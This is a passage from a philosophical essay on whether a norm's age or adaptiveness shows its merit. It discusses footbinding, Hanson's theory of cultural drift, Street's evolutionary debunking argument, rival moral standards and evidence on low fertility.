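Footbinding lasted in China for about a thousand years. Mothers bent their young daughters' toes under the sole and bandaged the feet tightly to keep them small, which caused great pain and left many women barely able to walk. Someone in 1850 who judged norms by their age and by the wealth and sophistication of the society that kept them would have rated footbinding very highly.

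Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, explains how a harmful practice like footbinding could last. (Infibulation is a severe form of female genital cutting.) Footbinding was a convention that each family followed because the others did. A family that didn't bind its daughter's feet probably couldn't have found her a husband. Mackie traces both practices to ancient empires in which powerful men kept many women and wanted to be sure the children were theirs. Once families needed bound feet to marry off their daughters, footbinding could continue without the original reason.

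To illustrate the trap with invented numbers, suppose a daughter's marriage is worth 10 to her family and binding her feet reduces that benefit by 3. Where nearly every family wants a bound bride for its son, a bound daughter is sure to marry, which leaves her family with 7. An unbound daughter has a 5 per cent chance of marrying, so her family can expect only 0.5. Each family therefore binds its daughters, although every family would have 10 if nobody did.

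Mackie adds that people can be caught in a "belief trap", a belief that is too risky to test. Parents who suspected that a girl with unbound feet could live a respectable life would have had to risk their own daughter's future to find out.

Reformers ended the practice by forming associations of parents who promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Both promises were necessary, because the second gave the unbound daughters someone to marry. In the example above, leaving a daughter's feet unbound becomes the better choice once her chance of marrying exceeds 70 per cent. Thirty families with similar numbers of sons and daughters might reach that level among themselves without first persuading the rest of the district.

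Footbinding ended quickly. Big Think's *How to Change Society* gives Mackie's example of a group of families in the countryside south of Beijing, where 99 per cent of women born before 1890 had bound feet, but none of those born after 1919 did. China's Manchu rulers had tried to forbid footbinding two centuries earlier, but the ban failed because each family was in the same position as before when few others obeyed.

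Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates, who collected the memories of elderly village women, offer a serious alternative to Mackie's account. They argue that footbinding kept young girls sitting at spinning and other handwork, and that it declined when factory cloth made this work less valuable. If they are right, the norm served the household's income but harmed the girl. Its survival would then be evidence that it was useful to the household, but not that it was good for her.

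Some further evidence for Mackie's theory comes from Senegal. He had predicted that the same kind of pledge could end genital cutting in Africa. In a later summary, he reports learning in 1998 that Senegalese villagers who had never heard of his article had invented the pledge independently, and that it was spreading from village to village. UC San Diego's *It Takes a Village or 10 Collective Action Stops Harmful Social Practice* quotes him on parents who have their daughters cut: "They do it because they love their daughters".

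On either explanation, footbinding's thousand-year survival is almost no evidence of its merits, because a harmful convention that enforces itself survives about as easily as a harmless one. Manchu women and most Hakka women in China did not bind their feet, so selection had some variation to act on. But the selection that mattered took place in the marriage market, where it favoured women with bound feet.

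A defender of tradition can answer that anyone could see the pain, and that visible suffering easily outweighs a small presumption in favour of old norms. That seems right, but a convention persists in the same way when its harm is harder to see, and those are the cases where we would most like age to be a guide. Hanson can't easily deny this, because his worry about modern norms is that people can get stuck in bad patterns that nobody can leave on their own.

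### Norms backed by force

A norm may also survive because rulers enforced it. Cofnas discusses an objection that Durham, and later Joseph Fracchia and the biologist Richard Lewontin, made to theories in which norms spread mainly by voluntary copying. Lewontin's example is that Bavarians are mostly Catholic and Westphalians mostly Protestant, which he attributes to a 1555 agreement that let each German ruler enforce his own religion and expel people who refused it. In 1492 Isabella and Ferdinand of Spain ordered Jews to convert, leave or die. The long dominance of Catholicism in Spain afterwards is poor evidence that the converts found it a better way to live.

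Selection acts on rulers too, since a king who imposes ruinous norms sometimes loses to a neighbour with better ones. But these contests reward revenue and soldiers. Serfdom can supply both, and serfs, who aren't allowed to leave, gain nothing from the state's success.

Cofnas's own theory is more favorable to old norms, or at least to the very oldest. He argues that in early human bands, majority coalitions deliberately made rules for the common good and enforced them together. This challenges Hayek's view that people seldom understand the rules that benefit them. Two sets of experiments are relevant to the dispute.

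In one experiment, players chose in each of thirty rounds between a group whose members could punish each other and a group without punishment. Most began in the group without it, saw cooperation collapse, and moved. Henrich took this to show that people can't foresee which institutions will serve them best. Cofnas objects that the players had no chance to talk. In experiments by Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues, two groups talked before they started. Both quickly agreed on a plan and on penalties for breaking it, and their returns averaged about 95 per cent after fees and fines.

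A game that lasts an afternoon is much easier to understand than a society, so these results don't refute Hayek. They do suggest that people sometimes know what a rule is for. If most adults in a band could change a rule and chose not to, its survival is decent evidence that it suited them, but much weaker evidence that it suited anyone who had no say. It therefore helps to ask of any old norm whether the people it harmed had the power to end it, which slaves and six-year-old girls did not.

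### The case for caution

In 2017 the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell criticised what they call evoconservatism, the use of evolutionary theory to argue against moral reform. They were defending "proper de-moralization", in which people stop condemning something that was never wrong. Lending money at interest is a plausible example. Norms against such things are "surplus moral constraints", which limit people's freedom without justification. Evoconservatives warn that removing these norms is arrogant, because the norms may have functions that reformers can't see.

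Buchanan and Powell reply that cultural evolution produces useless and even destructive norms as well as useful ones. Boyd and Richerson showed in 1992 that people can sustain almost any rule, whatever its effects, if they punish both those who break it and those who fail to punish. A norm may also outlast the conditions that made it useful, or serve a purpose that something else could serve better. A rule against sex before marriage, for instance, may once have prevented the birth of children nobody could provide for, but contraception can now do that with less interference in people's lives. Cofnas notes that Buchanan and Powell also think norms tied to a group's identity can become entrenched because so much else in the culture connects to them.

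These points show that a norm isn't necessarily useful just because it is old. The best conservative reply is that it can make sense to keep an old norm even if it is probably useless, much as it makes sense to insure a house that probably won't burn down. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the norm is useless and dropping it would bring a gain of 1, and a 10 per cent chance that it prevents a disaster that would bring a loss of 20. The expected result of dropping it is 0.9 − 2, or −1.1. Entrenchment supports this reply, because removing a norm that is connected to many others may have more side effects.

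One way to reduce the risk is to try the change on a small scale first. If a trial always revealed the disaster in time and had almost no downside of its own, the expected result would rise to about 0.9. But if it missed half of the disasters, the result would be 0.9 − 1, or −0.1, and the conservative would still be narrowly right. So a lot depends on how soon the harm would show. In *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*, Hanson proposes that people should innovate only as fast as they get feedback. He thinks that over the last few centuries people could quite feasibly have embraced new technology while mostly keeping older attitudes to government, war, marriage and work. In *More Fatal Conceits* he goes further than Hayek, saying that our usual kinds of rational analysis have proved inadequate for changing morals while keeping them adaptive.

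Hanson's rule is sensible when waiting does little harm, but waiting is often harmful. He lists the norm against slavery among the large modern changes, and it would have been monstrous to tell slaves in 1800 to wait two centuries while others studied the long-run effects of freeing them. Nobody can observe the effects of a change until somebody makes it. If Chinese parents had waited for proof before they stopped binding their daughters' feet, more girls would have been crippled each year.

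The rule also gives people who want to revive old norms less support than they might expect. Peasants tested their marriage customs in villages without pensions, contraception or paid work for most women. Reviving those customs in a modern city would be another innovation, and its effects on the society's health might take just as long to appear.

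## Whether critics of fitness have a better standard

Critics usually reject fitness as a standard because of moral judgements they feel sure of. They think that slavery was wrong even where it was profitable, and that footbinding was cruel however long it lasted. Hanson can fairly question this certainty, because his critics learned their morals from modern culture. If that culture has drifted, their objections to fitness may be part of the drift.

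### The charge that the judge has drifted

Hanson makes this charge most directly in *Your Conscience Is Not A Moral Oracle*. He compares moral judgement to a murder trial, where a body or a video is direct evidence and a rumour is very indirect evidence. He thinks modern people are wrong to treat their moral feelings as direct evidence of right and wrong, because those feelings come mostly from genes, parents, teachers and other role models. At best, the feelings show that a moral view has lasted a while, and they show even less when views change quickly. He accepts that a culture needs people to obey their consciences, but he doesn't want conscience to decide what the culture's morals should be.

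In *Mistaking Context for Virtue*, Hanson describes one way a sincere conviction could arise by mistake. He imagines giving the elites of 1700 today's wealth, technology and factual knowledge without letting them meet anyone from today. He expects they would behave quite differently from us, and he takes the difference as a sign of how far values have changed. Activism can't explain all of that change, since hardly anyone campaigned, for example, for people to marry after establishing themselves instead of before. Hanson suggests that when admired people change their behaviour because their circumstances have changed, onlookers attribute the change to better values and try to live up to them.

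Suppose that well-off parents start spending two more hours a week with their children because families are smaller and schools are more competitive. Onlookers attribute this to devotion, and people come to expect another hour from a good parent. That leads them to expect another half-hour, and so on, with each increase half the size of the last. The standard ends up four hours higher, though only two of those hours were a response to circumstances. People also come to believe that earlier parents neglected their children.

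Hanson presents this only as a hypothesis, and his readers were divided. One had never noticed people in the United States treating early or late marriage as a virtue, and thought women mostly put off marriage because they can. Another pointed out that people copy the prestigious, so late marriage could have spread without any mistake about motives. But the second reader also thought the mistake might explain why some fashions become moral norms.

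Errors like these could go uncorrected for a long time if feedback on moral norms is as slow as Hanson thinks. One reader of *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift* replied with cases where people did notice a problem and change course, including wet-nursing, child labor in factories and the self-esteem movement of the 1990s. These are good examples of feedback, but people learned how children were faring, not whether the society would last longer, which is what Hanson wants to know. These cases suggest that people can check a norm's effects on welfare much sooner than its effects on fitness.

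Hanson doubts that it helps critics to base their objections on ethical theory and not just on feeling. In *Four Sets of Abstract Moral Systems*, he observes that people make collective moral choices about religion, politics, law and personal behaviour, and that each area has its own family of theories. Utilitarianism and virtue ethics belong to personal behaviour, while liberalism and socialism belong to politics. A general moral theory should work in all four areas, so he takes the separation as a reason to doubt that any of these theories is general. He suspects that they serve more to display intelligence and hold coalitions together than to guide particular choices.

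The separation is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of these theories answer different questions. Mysticism is about how people can know God, and legal positivism is about what makes a rule a law. Someone can accept both and still need a theory about when to break a promise. Some theories also cross the boundaries. Jeremy Bentham, an early utilitarian, spent much of his career applying his theory to law and government.

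Hanson also concludes that ethical systems should recommend only behaviour that enforcement can make in a person's own interest, since selection works against self-sacrifice and against listening to those who recommend it. Under this rule, ethics could not recommend hiding a refugee from a murderous government, because anyone who does so can expect punishment and no reward. One reader objected that this removes the ethical part of ethics. Selection may explain why few people take such risks, but that doesn't make it a mistake to admire those who do.

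### Street's dilemma

Hanson's charge concerns values that selection has failed to correct. Sharon Street, a philosopher, raised a similar doubt about values that selection did shape, in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Her target is realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them, even after careful reflection. Her argument goes as follows:

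1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. Realists must say whether this influence had anything to do with the truth about value.
3. If it had nothing to do with the truth, most of our value judgements are probably wrong, unless we have been extraordinarily lucky.
4. If it was connected with the truth, realists need to explain how. The obvious explanation is that ancestors who could recognise moral truths left more descendants.
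5. Another explanation of the same judgements works better and doesn't mention moral truths.
6. So realists have no satisfactory account of how selection is related to the truths they believe in.

Street thinks selection shaped basic tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's urge to protect its young, and that these tendencies later influenced the judgements people put into words. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel that they ought to kill other men's infants. The first step therefore doesn't require a gene for each moral opinion.

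To explain the third step, she compares selection to the wind and tides that carry a boat whose owner wants to reach Bermuda. The boat could drift there only by luck, and people would need similar luck to reach the moral truth. If selection shapes people's answers to twenty unrelated moral questions without regard to the truth, and each question has two possible answers, they have about a 2 per cent chance of getting at least fifteen right and about a one in a million chance of getting all twenty right.

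People can also change their values by thinking about them and correcting them. Street agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal, but reflection always tests some value judgements against others. If selection distorted them all, people can only check distorted judgements against each other. The judgements may then agree and still be wrong, like clocks set from the same wrong clock.

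Street calls the rival explanation in the fifth step the adaptive link account. A Venus flytrap closes when an insect lands in it, and this response helps the plant survive. Judging that a favour is a reason to return it also links a circumstance to a useful response. People who made this judgement gained partners and left more descendants, and they would have done so whether or not the judgement was true. Street considers this account simpler and clearer than the one in which selection tracks moral truth, and more informative about why people make the judgements they do. Artiga (2015) disagrees in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, arguing that the three main objections to a tracking relation all fail.

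Street rejects realism but doesn't conclude that nothing matters. She holds that truths about value depend on people's attitudes, for example on what they would still accept after making their judgements consistent. On that view, there is no independent truth that selection could have led people away from.

### Between selection and drift

The two charges leave the critic of fitness to choose between values that are suspect for different reasons. Most people judge that parents should look after their children, but Street's argument makes this judgement suspect because selection would have favoured it whether or not it was true. Many people now also judge that men and women deserve equal treatment. That judgement is suspect on Hanson's argument, since it spread too recently for slow selection among societies to have tested it. Defending a value against one charge can strengthen the other,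 because the faster a value spread, the less likely it is that natural selection produced it and the more it looks like drift.

But Hanson and Street mean different things when they call a value unreliable. Hanson argues that drifted values are a poor guide to what is adaptive, which matters only to someone who already wants such a guide. To show that they are also a poor guide to what is right, he would have to assume that selection favours what is right, and Street's argument gives reasons to doubt that assumption. If both arguments succeed, they cast doubt on moral beliefs in general, which doesn't support using fitness as the standard.

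The belief that we should judge norms by their adaptiveness is also open to questions about its origin. If a few modern intellectuals have simply taken it up, it is at least as open to the charge of drift as its rivals. If it comes from an old attachment to survival, it is among the clearest examples of the judgements that Street says selection would favour, since the first on her list is that promoting one's survival counts in favour of doing something.

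Hanson's best answer is the survival argument, which doesn't depend on any moral truth. But that argument takes a person's values as given. If a woman values open inquiry, Hanson can use that value to persuade her to care about the birth rate. He can't then tell her that the value is worthless because it came from cultural drift, since his argument relied on it.

### How far the doubt reaches

One reply to Street is that natural selection explains less of morality than she supposes. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* accuses her of choosing convenient examples. Many people believe that racism is deplorable, or that we should protect the interests of future generations, and it is hard to see how either belief helped our ancestors reproduce. Other beliefs would have helped people reproduce but are rare, such as the belief that a man may kill his stepchildren.

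The same paper questions the biological theory behind her examples. Its main formula is Hamilton's rule, which makes precise the reasoning in the earlier case of the woman who helps bring up her sister's children. Selection favours helping a relative when

$$rB - C > 0$$

Here $r$ is how closely the two are related, $B$ is the benefit to the relative and $C$ is the cost to the helper, both measured in offspring. For a parent and child, $r$ is a half. If helping loses the parent one expected offspring and gains the child three, $rB - C$ is 0.5, and selection favours helping. If the child gains only 1.5, $rB - C$ is −0.25, and selection favours refusing. So the theory sometimes predicts conflict within families. Street could answer that she claims only that people see a relative's interests as one reason among others. A more serious difficulty is that the rule explains behaviour, which doesn't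 require moral beliefs, since ants help their sisters without thinking that they ought to.

Moral norms also vary widely. In *Moral Learning*, Nichols (2026) gives the example of the Mbuti of central Africa, who think it wrong to steal from each other but acceptable to take from outsiders. First cousins may marry in Saudi Arabia but not in parts of Korea. In parts of south India, a person may marry the child of a mother's brother but not of a mother's sister. These differences suggest that people learn much of their morality from their culture. Attitudes to slavery and to women have also changed much faster than genes could.

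This reply considerably weakens Street's argument, but it also helps Hanson's, because if culture supplies most of the content of morality, cultural drift can change most of it. However, reasoning may be another source. People can work out that they should cover their heads in strong sun without a special instinct or an inherited custom. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* suggests that a very general norm against indiscriminate harm may be similar, a solution that intelligent people keep finding for themselves. Such a norm would be neither a product of natural selection nor a result of drift.

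Another reply is that selection and morality may be connected, because morality may partly be about cooperation. Baumard, André and Sperber argue in *A mutualistic approach to morality* that our ancestors competed to be chosen as partners. If two hunters regularly share a kill, one who insists on most of the meat will soon hunt alone, while one who accepts very little will be exploited. The best strategy is to divide the benefits and the work impartially. If morality is partly about fair terms of cooperation, selection gave people some ability to recognise them. The philosophers Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser defend a partial vindication of morality along these lines.

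Competition for partners gives nobody a reason to be fair to people who have nothing to offer or who, like slaves, can't leave. It can explain why the Mbuti don't steal from each other, but not why they should stop stealing from outsiders. So this reply supports some moral beliefs much better than others, and it doesn't support several that modern critics of fitness care about most. It also needs an argument that fair cooperation is what morality is about, which biology can't supply.

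The last reply is that everyone has to start from some values. Street herself says that reflection must treat some judgements as fixed for the time being, and this applies to Hanson too. In *The Elephant In The Op-ed*, he admits that when he gets people to look at cultural evolution in the abstract, from outside their own culture, few of them feel much reason to care. In *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*, he advises people to "change hows, not whys", meaning to experiment with means and leave basic ends alone. This advice has the same difficulty, because if the ends have already drifted, keeping them fixed preserves the drift, and he needs a standard to choose which earlier ends to go back to.

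This doesn't make every starting point equally good. A person can ask whether she would keep a judgement once she learned what caused it. Suppose she thinks early marriage is irresponsible only because people she admires marry late. She may well give up that view when she learns that they married late because they were at university longer. But learning that natural selection made toothache unpleasant gives her no reason to stop minding it.

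### Whether the liberal trend is moral progress

Some philosophers think modern values are largely discoveries, which would answer the charge of drift. Michael Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that values have become more liberal over human history and that sceptics like Street can't explain this. He uses "liberal" to mean, roughly, treating people as moral equals and opposing needless violence and coercion. Random drift would take different societies in different directions, so a shared direction needs an explanation. Huemer's explanation is that liberalism is objectively correct and people are gradually discovering this.

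Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered with a dialogue, *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), in which the speakers discuss why clothes became plainer. Ornate clothes once showed that their wearer was rich. After the Industrial Revolution almost anyone could afford them, so they stopped being impressive and the rich began dressing simply. This happened across many countries, yet nobody concludes that plain clothing is objectively correct. One speaker then suggests that growing wealth also changed morality, and mentions that Hanson had just made this argument.

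Hanson's version is the return to forager ways, which also explains the shared direction. *Staying Like Foragers* describes forager bands as fairly equal because the weak combined to restrain anyone who tried to dominate them. If people everywhere have inherited similar inclinations, growing rich would tend to move them all back toward that equality. In his thesis, Cofnas also gives a debunking explanation of moral progress, and he concludes that the joint evolution of genes and culture could have tracked moral truth but probably didn't.

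If growing wealth would produce the trend whether or not liberalism is true, the trend is little evidence either way. Huemer's defenders can reply that wealth helps people make discoveries. It paid for the microscopes that revealed bacteria, for example, and that is no reason to doubt that bacteria exist. But anyone who does doubt it can look through a microscope, and it is much less clear how to check whether a moral belief is true. A partial test would be to see what happens to liberal values when a rich, liberal society becomes poor. They should weaken if they depended on wealth, but mostly last if they were discoveries, as scientific knowledge does in a depression. This test wouldn't be decisive, because hardship can lead people to act against what they know.

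A trend towards one's own values is also easy to see from any point in history. A Christian in France in 1300 could look back on a thousand years in which his religion had spread across Europe and infer, by similar reasoning, that it was true.

People today also disagree about whether morals have improved. Beauchamp (2026), in *Everyone thinks America is in moral decline. Everyone is wrong*, cites a Gallup survey in which 80 per cent of Americans said moral values were getting worse. He thinks the evidence on attitudes and behaviour looks more like progress. Only some of this disagreement is about facts. Someone who considers piety a virtue will see falling church attendance as a moral decline in itself, whatever surveys show about kindness or honesty.

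Even if Huemer is wrong, critics of fitness lose only one possible way to confirm their values. An opponent of slavery in 1800 didn't need a long trend in her favour, because she could point to what slavery did to slaves.

### Welfare, endorsement and rights

Critics of fitness still have to say what standard they would use instead. In *We Must Change How We Source Morality*, Hanson proposes that people stop working out their morals for themselves and rely more on some system of specialists. A reader asked how anyone would measure the specialists' success. Engineers can be judged by whether their bridges stand, but a moral expert might aim at survival, democratic approval, market success or philosophical insight.

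Three rival standards are welfare, informed endorsement by the people who live under a norm, and respect for rights. A hypothetical town can show how the standards differ. For generations its elders have assigned every fifteen-year-old a trade, and nobody may refuse. Then the town lets young people choose.

Under the old custom of assigning trades, each of a hundred people had a welfare of 7. Now eighty have work they like and a welfare of 7.5, but twenty can't find work and have a welfare of 2, so the average is 6.4. Of the hundred, 65 prefer the new arrangement after living both ways and hearing how everyone else has fared. The town also runs short of millers and smiths, and it slowly loses people to neighbouring towns that still assign trades.

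| Standard | What counts as degradation | Verdict on the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness of the town | Losing members to its rivals | Worse |
| Welfare | People's lives going less well | Worse: the average falls from 7 to 6.4 |
| Informed endorsement | People rejecting the norm when they know the alternatives | Better: 65 of 100 prefer it |
| Rights | People losing a freedom or protection they are entitled to | Better: nobody forces them into a trade |

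Welfare has the best defence against the charge of drift, at least for severe suffering. People in every known culture have tried to avoid great pain, and Hanson himself calls it an easy truth that suffering tends to be bad. Street would point out that selection made pain unpleasant, and she also argues against realism about its badness. But a realist can reply that pain is bad because of how it feels to the person in pain, so people don't need a special faculty to detect its badness.

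The defence is weaker for other parts of welfare. A young man in the town may rate his life at 2 because he is hungry, or because his culture has taught him that a person without a career is a failure. In the second case, a change in shared values can alter his welfare even if nothing else in his life changes. Views about whose welfare counts have changed too, and the average depends on whom we include. If the number of people also changes, the standard needs some way to compare populations of different sizes.

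Endorsement is the standard most exposed to drift, because people tend to approve of what they grew up with. The town's next generation might drop apprenticeships, and the one after that might stop expecting adults to work. Each generation could approve of its own change, even though the founders would have hated the result. If only present approval counted, a culture could drift any distance without its members ever noticing a loss.

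The requirement that people be informed reduces this problem. If Hanson is right that onlookers mistake changed circumstances for virtue, they should learn this before anyone counts their approval. Some would then withdraw it, so his theory of drift could improve the endorsement standard instead of refuting it. People also need to see real alternatives. Gaus (2018) argues in *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order* that moral diversity is a resource that free societies use to discover better ways of living. If so, people who judge norms by endorsement have their own reason to share Hanson's worry about a single world culture, whose members would have little to compare their lives with. Those who use the endorsement standard also have to decide what the 65 owe to the 35 who preferred the old custom.

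Once people adopt rights as a standard, what counts as a violation doesn't change with opinion. If a whole town came to approve of forcing orphans into the mines, doing so would still violate the orphans' rights. But drift could affect which rights people recognise, and the idea that everyone has rights is itself fairly recent and spread through the kind of activism that Hanson distrusts. The best defence is to look at how the people a norm harms have responded to it. Slaves ran away and rebelled long before anyone wrote a declaration of rights, so their objection to slavery can't be a product of modern fashion. No such history supports a right to choose one's trade, which may owe more to recent taste. Rights also don't cover everything that matters, because a town could lose all its music and most of its friendships without violating anyone's rights.

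A verdict is more secure when the three standards agree, because each is open to different doubts. They agree about footbinding, which caused great pain to girls who had no power to refuse it, and which families gave up within a generation once their daughters could marry without it. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the standards were independent, since modern thinkers have shaped all three. The standards disagree about the town. Its loss of people matters to anyone who wants its way of life to continue, but that loss doesn't determine how much security a free choice of trade is worth.

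## Low fertility as a test of the standard

Populations may soon shrink in much of the world because couples have fewer than two children on average. Low fertility is Hanson's clearest example of values going wrong. It is a good test of the fitness standard because many people with no interest in fitness also worry about it. If their reasons are sufficient, fitness may add nothing to the case against values that lower births.

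### Where birth rates stand

A country's total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she had them at the current rate for women of each age. A population replaces itself at about 2.1 where nearly all girls survive to adulthood, and at a slightly higher rate where more of them die young. The Philippine news report *UN agency* (2026) gives the United Nations Population Fund's latest world figure as 2.2. The world rate was 3.3 in 1990, according to the research institute IISD.

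The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gave an 80 per cent probability that world population would peak this century. Its central projection was a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a fall to 10.2 billion in 2100. These are still the UN's latest projections, because budget cuts have delayed the next edition until 2027, according to *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*.

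They may already be too high. Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) notes that China had 5.6 births per thousand people in 2025, whereas the UN had expected 6.2. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes a 2026 paper in which Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick put the world's fertility rate at no more than 2.19 and its replacement rate at 2.20. They accept that this gap is smaller than the likely error in the data. They expect world population to peak at about nine billion around 2056.

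Very low fertility is no longer confined to rich countries. Qazinform gives 2025 fertility rates of 1.51 for Mexico, 1.35 for Iran, 1.01 for Colombia and 0.87 for Thailand. AP's *World population is projected to grow* reports a UN projection that China's population will fall from 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100. But the UN expects the populations of nine countries, including Niger and Angola, to double between 2024 and 2054.

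A population can go on growing for decades after its fertility falls below replacement. Schoen (2018), in *The time to decline*, counts a group of people born together and their living descendants. If each generation is three-quarters the size of the one before and everyone lives to 85, the count takes 150 years to fall below its starting number, because several generations are alive at once. A population of ten billion shrinking at that rate would fall to about 2.4 billion in five generations and 560 million in ten.

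### Whether small families gain descendants later

Low fertility might be adaptive if it were an investment. Parents with two children can spend more on each than parents with six. If this makes the children richer, and their wealth lets later generations have more children, the small family could eventually have more descendants than the large one.

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested this with unusually good records. They took 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929 and used national registers to find all their descendants born by the end of 2009. They also knew the class of each person's parents and how many children those parents had, so they could compare the descendants of small and large families over several generations.

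Small families produced more successful descendants. Children from families of one or two had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than children from families of seven or more. That is roughly the gap between the middle pupil in a year and one who does better than 63 per cent of the others. They were also much more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. The advantage was largest in families that were already well off. Some of it persisted among great-grandchildren, but it faded. The size of the original family explained 2 per cent of the variation in education among the children and 0.3 per cent among the great-grandchildren.

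The extra success didn't lead to more descendants. Grandchildren and great-grandchildren from the smaller families were no more likely to survive or marry, and they didn't have more children. To measure long-term fitness, Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, and multiplied this by how closely the descendant was related to the original person. A granddaughter who could expect one more child added a quarter to her grandparent's score. People's fitness by this measure rose steadily with the number of children they had themselves, with a correlation of 0.84. No intermediate number did best, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off in the largest families.

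This makes it much harder to call the small-family norm adaptive for the people who follow it. However, the evidence comes from one part of one country with a generous welfare state, and the fitness estimates assume that Swedish birth and death rates stay as they were in 2009. A defender of the investment theory could also argue that wealth protects families in a famine or a war, when poorer families die out. Sweden had no such disaster in those years, so the study can't rule this out. But such disasters would have to be severe and frequent enough to offset the disadvantage of small families, which shows no sign of reversing in ordinary conditions.

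Goodman and colleagues also measured marks and incomes relative to those of other people. A child from a small family may get a university place that would otherwise have gone to a child from a large one, but if every family became smaller, their children couldn't all move ahead of each other. Some of what parents gain by having fewer children may therefore disappear when everyone does the same.

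### Three centuries of doubling

In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson forecasts an Amish and Haredi takeover, assuming that both groups keep doubling every twenty years. Both have recently grown at about that rate. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College estimates that the Amish population rose from about 178,000 in 2000 to about 400,000 in 2024, and that at least 85 per cent of people who grow up Amish join the church. The Israel Democracy Institute estimates that Israel's Haredi population grows by about 4 per cent a year, which would double it in about eighteen years. Estimates of how many Haredim leave vary more, partly because people can leave gradually.

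To go from 400,000 people to eight billion, the Amish would have to multiply by 20,000. If they double every twenty years, the time this takes is

$$t = 20 \times \log_2 20{,}000 \approx 286 \text{ years}$$

Another 286 years would bring them to 160 trillion, more than one person for every square metre of land on Earth. So the doubling has to stop eventually, and the forecast depends on whether it stops before or after these groups become the majority.

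The case for the forecast is that people from large families tend to want large families themselves, so they should make up a growing share of each generation. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled low fertility as something people acquire along with new ways of life, partly from their parents and partly from others. In their model, a single new way of life lowers fertility for a while, but fertility recovers as the more fertile families multiply. It stays low only if new ways of life that favour small families keep appearing. For example, late marriage might spread first, then long professional training, then a preference for travelling without children.

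Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, showed that a population can shrink forever even without new ways of life. Let $F$ be the average number of daughters a woman in the fertile group has, and $p$ the share of them who keep to its ways. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever

$$p \times F < 1$$

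In their example, women in the fertile group have 1.2 daughters each, and 80 per cent of those daughters stay in the group, so 100 fertile women are replaced by only 96. Other women have 0.33 daughters each, and a quarter of these daughters join the fertile group. In the long run, this adds about three recruits for every 100 fertile women, bringing the total to just under 99. The whole population then falls by a little over 1 per cent each generation, even though the fertile group has enough births to more than replace itself and daughters tend to take after their mothers.

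The two models treat leaving the fertile group differently. Kolk and colleagues let the chance of changing one's way of life depend on how common the alternatives are, so fewer people leave the group as the alternatives die out. Arenberg and colleagues mostly keep that chance fixed. Their assumption would be reasonable if each generation of a large religious group produced its own doubters, who then returned to small families on their own, but less so if people left mainly to join an attractive outside world.

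The Amish are far from shrinking in either case. If each couple has six children, each generation is three times the size of the last, and the group would still grow if it lost 60 per cent of its young people. If 85 per cent stay, the group would shrink only if fertility fell below about 2.4 children per woman.

It could fall that far over three centuries. Arenberg and colleagues found that the number of children women had by age thirty was declining in 46 of 48 mostly poorer countries. It also declined in all sixteen groups of Indian women they compared, divided by region, religion, education, and urban or rural residence. In the United States, religious women born in the 1970s had about a fifth fewer children than those born in the 1940s, and the decline among other women was about the same. Even Haredi fertility in Israel dropped from about 7.5 children per woman in the early 2000s to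 about 6.4 two decades later, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. Insular groups have maintained their birth rates better than most, but nobody has seen one do so after becoming a large part of the world's population, when it would have to run the hospitals and universities it now leaves to others.

### Worries that don't depend on fitness

*After the Spike* (2025), by the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, is the fullest recent argument that a shrinking world population would be bad. The title refers to the shape of a graph of world population, which was under a billion until about 1800, has passed eight billion, and could fall almost as steeply as it rose. Spears and Geruso, who also worked on the paper with Arenberg, want the population to level off instead, but they don't argue that any culture should outbreed another.

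Their main practical reason is that people benefit from each other's existence. Developing a treatment for a rare disease costs about the same however many patients there are. If it costs a billion dollars and a million people need it, each has to contribute a thousand dollars. If the world had a quarter of the people, each patient would have to contribute four thousand, and perhaps nobody would develop it. The same goes for bus routes, specialist shops and orchestras.

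New ideas depend on numbers in a similar way. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), the economist Charles Jones assumed that discoveries come from people, so that a smaller population makes fewer of them. In the simplest version of his model, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. If knowledge now grows at a rate $g$ and population falls at a rate $\eta$, the growth of knowledge slows down along with the population, and knowledge approaches a ceiling of

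$$A_{\text{final}} = A_{\text{now}} \times e^{g/\eta}$$

If knowledge now grows by 2 per cent a year, population falls by 1 per cent a year and discoveries don't get harder, the ceiling on knowledge is about 7.4 times its present level. If each doubling of knowledge cut the growth that a given number of researchers can produce to an eighth, the ceiling would be about 1.9 times the present level. As knowledge neared its ceiling, living standards would stagnate while the population dwindled.

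Jones allows that the problem could be avoided, for example through the automation of research or the spread of high-fertility groups. The share of people who do research could also rise, since many talented children never get the education it requires. These changes might delay the problem for a long time. Still, the model gives a reason to care about population that applies to all of humanity, regardless of which culture the researchers belong to.

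The most familiar worry about low fertility is the strain of supporting the old, which is smaller than it first looks because workers also have fewer children to support. Suppose people study for one generation, work for two and are retired for one. In a steady population, there are two hundred workers and a hundred children for every hundred retired people. If each generation is three-quarters the size of the one before, there are only 131 workers for every hundred retired people, so each worker supports 0.76 of a retired person instead of 0.5. But there are also only 42 children, so the number of dependants per worker, old and young together, rises only from 1 to 1.08.

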